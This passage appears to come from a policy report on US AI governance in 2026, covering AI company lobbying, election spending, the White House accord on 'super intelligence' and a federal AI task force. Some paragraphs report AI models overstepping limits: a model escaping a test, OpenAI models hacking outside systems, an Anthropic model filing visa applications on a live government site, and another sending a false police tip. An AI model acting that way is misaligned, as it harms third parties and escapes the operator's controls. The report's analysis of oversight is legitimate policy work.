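**Government contracts.** The agencies that shape release rules also buy AI. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office a list of requests, including that federal agencies use frontier systems. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the danger of falling out with such a customer. After the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, Anthropic lobbied on safety rules and defence contracts at the same time, often with the same officials.

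**Share listings.** The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* connects the two companies' record lobbying with their planned stock-market listings. If investors value a company at $1 trillion, a 2% fall in its share price is a loss of $20 billion, forty times the cost of the 30-day delay above. A government order that shut down the company's best model without warning, shortly before the listing, could easily cause a larger fall. Published criteria for such orders would give investors some idea of the risk.

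### What the lobbying filings show

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company. In the same quarter, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

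Nvidia has increased its lobbying spending most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had both set records in the first quarter, at $1.6 million and $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). These amounts are very small for companies of this size. In the example above, a 30-day delay would cost about $17 million a day, so Anthropic would recover its lobbying spending for the whole third quarter if it shortened the delay by three hours.

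*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by POGO, a group that monitors government, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, up 61% in a year. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia reports under tax law and the other two under lobbying law. That makes it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but it doesn't obviously explain why the totals differ.

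The filings show only in broad terms what companies discussed. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) described its issues at the end of 2025 as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Its report for the third quarter of 2026 was more specific, according to UA.News, and listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for sharing information. The first two are close to the subject of release rules, although OpenAI could have meant anything from a voluntary test to a licence.

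Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter has 25 entries under the heading for the computer industry. They include AI oversight, "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", export controls, Pentagon procurement and the renewal of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rule. They also include children's safety, health care and energy. Anthropic repeats much of this list under other headings and gives only one total for everything, $1.97 million, so readers can't tell from the filing how much it spent on AI oversight. The amount would be about $79,000 if Anthropic divided the money evenly among the 25 entries, or nearly $1 million if half went to oversight.

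In its filing for January to March, Anthropic (2026) listed contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House. In its filing for the next quarter, it added the Commerce and Treasury departments. Officials from both departments dealt with Anthropic over the June shutdown of its models, so some of these contacts were probably about the shutdown, although the filing doesn't give their dates.

PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, lists federal rules on new models among the main lobbying issues of the summer, along with data centres and open-weight models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

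Lobbying filings don't divide spending by issue or show which side a company took. Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*, a critical profile, says OpenAI's $1.02 million in first-quarter lobbying was spent to "stymie regulation". Some of it may have been, but the filing can't prove that. Exame points out that a company may support parts of a bill it lists and oppose others, so its public positions are a better guide to what it wants.

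Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. That is about three lobbyists for every five voting members of Congress.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate's campaign.

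Leading the Future is the main group on the industry's side. Its early donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta set up its own groups for state elections, with $20 million for one in California and $45 million for another.

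Anthropic paid for much of the opposition. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Each Anthropic employee can also give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, a conventional committee that donates to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

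NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results after the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter safety rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |
| Notable success | Defeat of Alex Bores in a New York primary | Election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel |
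| Notable failure | Defeat of Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina | Defeat of Alex Bores |

Leading the Future saw 85% of its candidates elected, compared with 59% for Public First. But it backed many people in safe seats, some with little record on AI, who would probably have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks concentrated on primaries and largely stayed out of the general elections. The November results are therefore weaker evidence of voters' views of either group than the totals suggest.

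The most direct contest was the June 2026 congressional primary in New York, where Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future, a group funded partly by OpenAI's president, helped defeat him by spending about $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI had publicly supported the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, while also calling for a federal law.

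Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and many of his colleagues disagreed with him. After strong protests from employees, he dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Outsiders can still reasonably wonder whether the company's statement or its president's donation better predicts what OpenAI will do on the next bill.

Leading the Future and Public First have both supported legislators who are now writing federal rules. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his 2 June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two days later, he and Lori Trahan published their draft to override state frontier laws for three years. Leading the Future said it was supporting a legislator who had already shown leadership on AI, and nothing suggests that its money changed the draft. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, who helped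 release the SAFE AI Act outline in November, and Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission.

Campaign spending doesn't guarantee that politicians will side with the spender. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its biggest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

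A group that wants to stop bills needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them, because opponents can block a bill at several stages. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Public First outspent Leading the Future on elections, which contradicts Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, is closer to the truth about individual donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues, and Musk spent more than $445 million.

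### Whether large developers want rules to keep out competitors

In 2023, Yann LeCun accused big AI companies of wanting regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million safety audit takes less than 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 billion, but 5% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A large company might therefore accept a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its smaller rivals a much larger share of their revenue.

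Whether this happens depends on whom a rule covers. Suppose a start-up with $30 million in yearly revenue has spent $400 million on AI in the past three years and has trained its first frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The laws and bills differ greatly in how they would treat it.

| Law or bill | What the start-up would have to do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a short transparency report at release and report serious incidents |
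| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Publish a transparency report at release and report serious incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because it earns too little |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Join government testing before release, or owe at least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced work, then get a charter and approval for each release |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs no audit until it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of $333 million a year. For a company at that threshold, a $5 million audit would cost about 1.5% of its average yearly AI spending, which is annoying but unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

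The charge is much stronger against testing and licensing rules that apply to everyone. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, 30 days of penalties would take the start-up's entire annual revenue. A pause would be worse, because a company with one unreleased model might run out of money while it waited a year for a new department to open, whereas OpenAI could keep selling its existing products.

Large developers have not generally campaigned for rules of this kind since 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although its $100 million cost threshold would have exempted nearly all small companies. Anthropic's transparency proposal also exempts small companies. These positions suggest that burdening start-ups was not the large developers' main aim. Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many start-ups, have funded the same super PAC as OpenAI's president, so the division between big and small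 companies is less clear than LeCun implied.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is better evidence for the charge. It would have required licences for large data centres as well as models, and Microsoft owned some of the few data centres big enough to need a licence. Whatever Microsoft's reasons for the proposal, an established cloud company could have met the licence conditions more easily than a newcomer.

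Established companies can also gain an advantage without a legal threshold. The largest developers commented on the government's unpublished review framework in the summer of 2026, while most small ones never saw it. Antitrust protection for sharing safety information could also favor the largest developers. If they shared warnings about jailbreaks only with each other, their models would become harder to attack and more attractive to customers. Congress could prevent this by requiring them to share the warnings with any developer above the compute threshold.

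Regulation may harm developers of open-weight models more than it harms small companies. Many rules are written as if a developer still controls its model after release, but a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. Meta is too large to benefit from exemptions for small companies. A strict duty to keep control of a model would therefore badly hurt Meta's open releases but barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to models on computers they control. Closed developers could support such a duty on safety grounds and also gain customers from it.

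## The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't require a company to test a model before release or hold back a model that does badly. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

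The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Most reports name Brockman, but AP names Sam Altman instead. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

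### What each commitment means for a release

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text, which describes "four layers of controls and audits" and contains a few general promises.

**Internal controls.** Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This promise is the most relevant to release, because a company that monitors a model during training should learn about a dangerous ability before outsiders can use it. But the accord sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. The promise about hacking isn't limited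 to released models, so it would cover a model that escapes from a test, as in the Hugging Face breach.

A team inside each company checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The team could recommend postponing a launch, but executives could overrule it. The companies promised to "empower" the team, but they did not promise to give it a veto or to keep it separate from the staff building the product.

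An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. Suppose a company designs its controls to flag only models that can break into a bank without human help. If the controls reliably flag such models, the auditor could approve the controls, even if the company is about to release a model that needs help with just one step of the attack. The audit also has no set schedule, so it could come months after a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method.

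An independent **board committee** receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can already tell a chief executive to delay a product, so a committee that read a worrying report before a launch might well do so. But the companies did not promise to show the committee a report before each launch or to seek its approval for the model. Directors may also hesitate to overrule a chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes.

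The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could eventually agree on test results that would rule out a release, but the accord commits them only to keep talking. Smaller developers are not included in these meetings, as the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes, although the standards may one day apply to them.

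The accord omits the 2023 commitments to test models before release and to report publicly on new models, so it is weaker on release. Its main additions are the board committee and the promise to monitor models continuously.

### What the text leaves out

The accord sets no deadlines. It applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but doesn't define a frontier model by compute, capability or any other measure, so each company can decide which of its models count. Trump's order on terminology asked officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, but that definition is unlikely to clarify which models are frontier models, because the term is meant to replace "artificial intelligence" in general.

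The companies also don't have to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but an unpublished report seems unlikely to do that. The accord gives nobody the power to delay a release and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

### How binding it is

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex, although the accord relies on outside auditors. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm, but that would not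 address a company that skipped its audit.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. White House adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The government may still have a legal way to enforce the accord. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company for breaking a public promise, as it might have done with the 2023 commitments. The FTC would find it much easier to prove that a company had falsely claimed to have an auditor than to prove that its controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define.

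Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government might punish a signatory with export controls, as it did Anthropic in June. The accord doesn't settle either question, so a signatory can't tell what officials might do, whether or not it keeps its promises.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law required them. The statement doesn't oblige any company to support a bill, and "these steps" means the four layers, not licensing or a power to block models. But the companies also called the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future", so they will find it harder to tell Congress that a law requiring outside audits would be unworkable.

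### The objection that companies can't police themselves

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which critics see as the problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race between developers. The race matters because the accord leaves each company to decide how much delay to accept after a bad audit.

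Critics gained an example on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord could have given the same warnings and been dismissed too. The board committee is the better safeguard because the team would report to directors as well as executives, but it would help only if the directors were willing to act.

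The main reply is that the companies can apply the accord at once while Congress deliberates. Under a timetable they later agreed with the White House, all six should have an external auditor by the end of 2026. The Illinois auditors and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would probably not report before 2028. A year or more of early audits could be quite valuable at the current pace of AI development.

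Cato adds that an auditor may find a flaw before it causes harm, and that if harm does occur, an audit can help a court tell recklessness from an accident. It approves of letting companies choose auditors that the government hasn't licensed, but that freedom may lower the quality of the audits. A company in a hurry has reason to choose a firm that promises a favourable audit in two weeks over one that offers a thorough audit in three months.

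*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes this argument and calls for rules to protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Financial auditing has such rules. Public companies in the United States also have internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees, much like the accord's four layers. But the law requires these of public companies, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a separate body to inspect their auditors.

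The accord also applies only to the companies that signed it. A new developer that never signed could ignore it without consequence, unless courts came to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, which could take years. The reply about speed is therefore a good defence of the accord for the next year or so, but a much weaker reason for Congress not to pass a law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

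On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

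Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development. In a September interview, he pointed out that other countries were continuing to develop the technology and said no American should think a pause was a good strategy, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports.

The task force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. On 16 October, Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force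 sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson, who could bring a case over a broken promise, leads the task force's committee on law enforcement, so he also helps to run the body that negotiates with the companies.

Most of its early work concerned incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice form failed to load. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Both incidents happened before the accord, so they didn't breach it. But Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip, which fell short of the accord's aim of identifying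 problems promptly.

The task force told developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", and put Michael in charge of designing an incident reporting system. It had not decided whether reporting would be mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force was considering mandatory reports, while Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* describes a preference for voluntary standards.

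On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, which seems to fit the visa applications. One practice bears on release more directly than anything in the accord. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should complete a structured risk assessment before they start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied, which leaves the decision with the company.

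Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. An audit under the accord can do the same, so a company's lawyers might prefer an auditor who writes down very little.

### What the companies had done by December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to the White House statement that Reuters quotes, the companies agreed to the following dates:

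- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. This order is not unreasonable, since companies need time to hire auditors and give them access, but an auditor who started work in early January might have no agreed standard to check the controls against. The reported terms don't include publication of the audits, a penalty for missed deadlines or any link to model releases.

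As of 4 December there was no clear public evidence that any signatory had named an auditor, completed an audit or convened a board committee under the accord. Some may have done so privately. None of the accord's deadlines had passed, so the lack of announcements didn't show that any company had broken its commitments.

Some companies had taken related steps. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, and Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a list of measures Anthropic had taken on its own. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so an embedded evaluator might count if it was independent and checked the company's controls. Neither company appears to have presented these steps as compliance with the accord.

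The signatories kept releasing models. By early December, thezvi was reviewing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The accord did not require an outside auditor to check OpenAI's controls before that release, and it is unclear whether one did.
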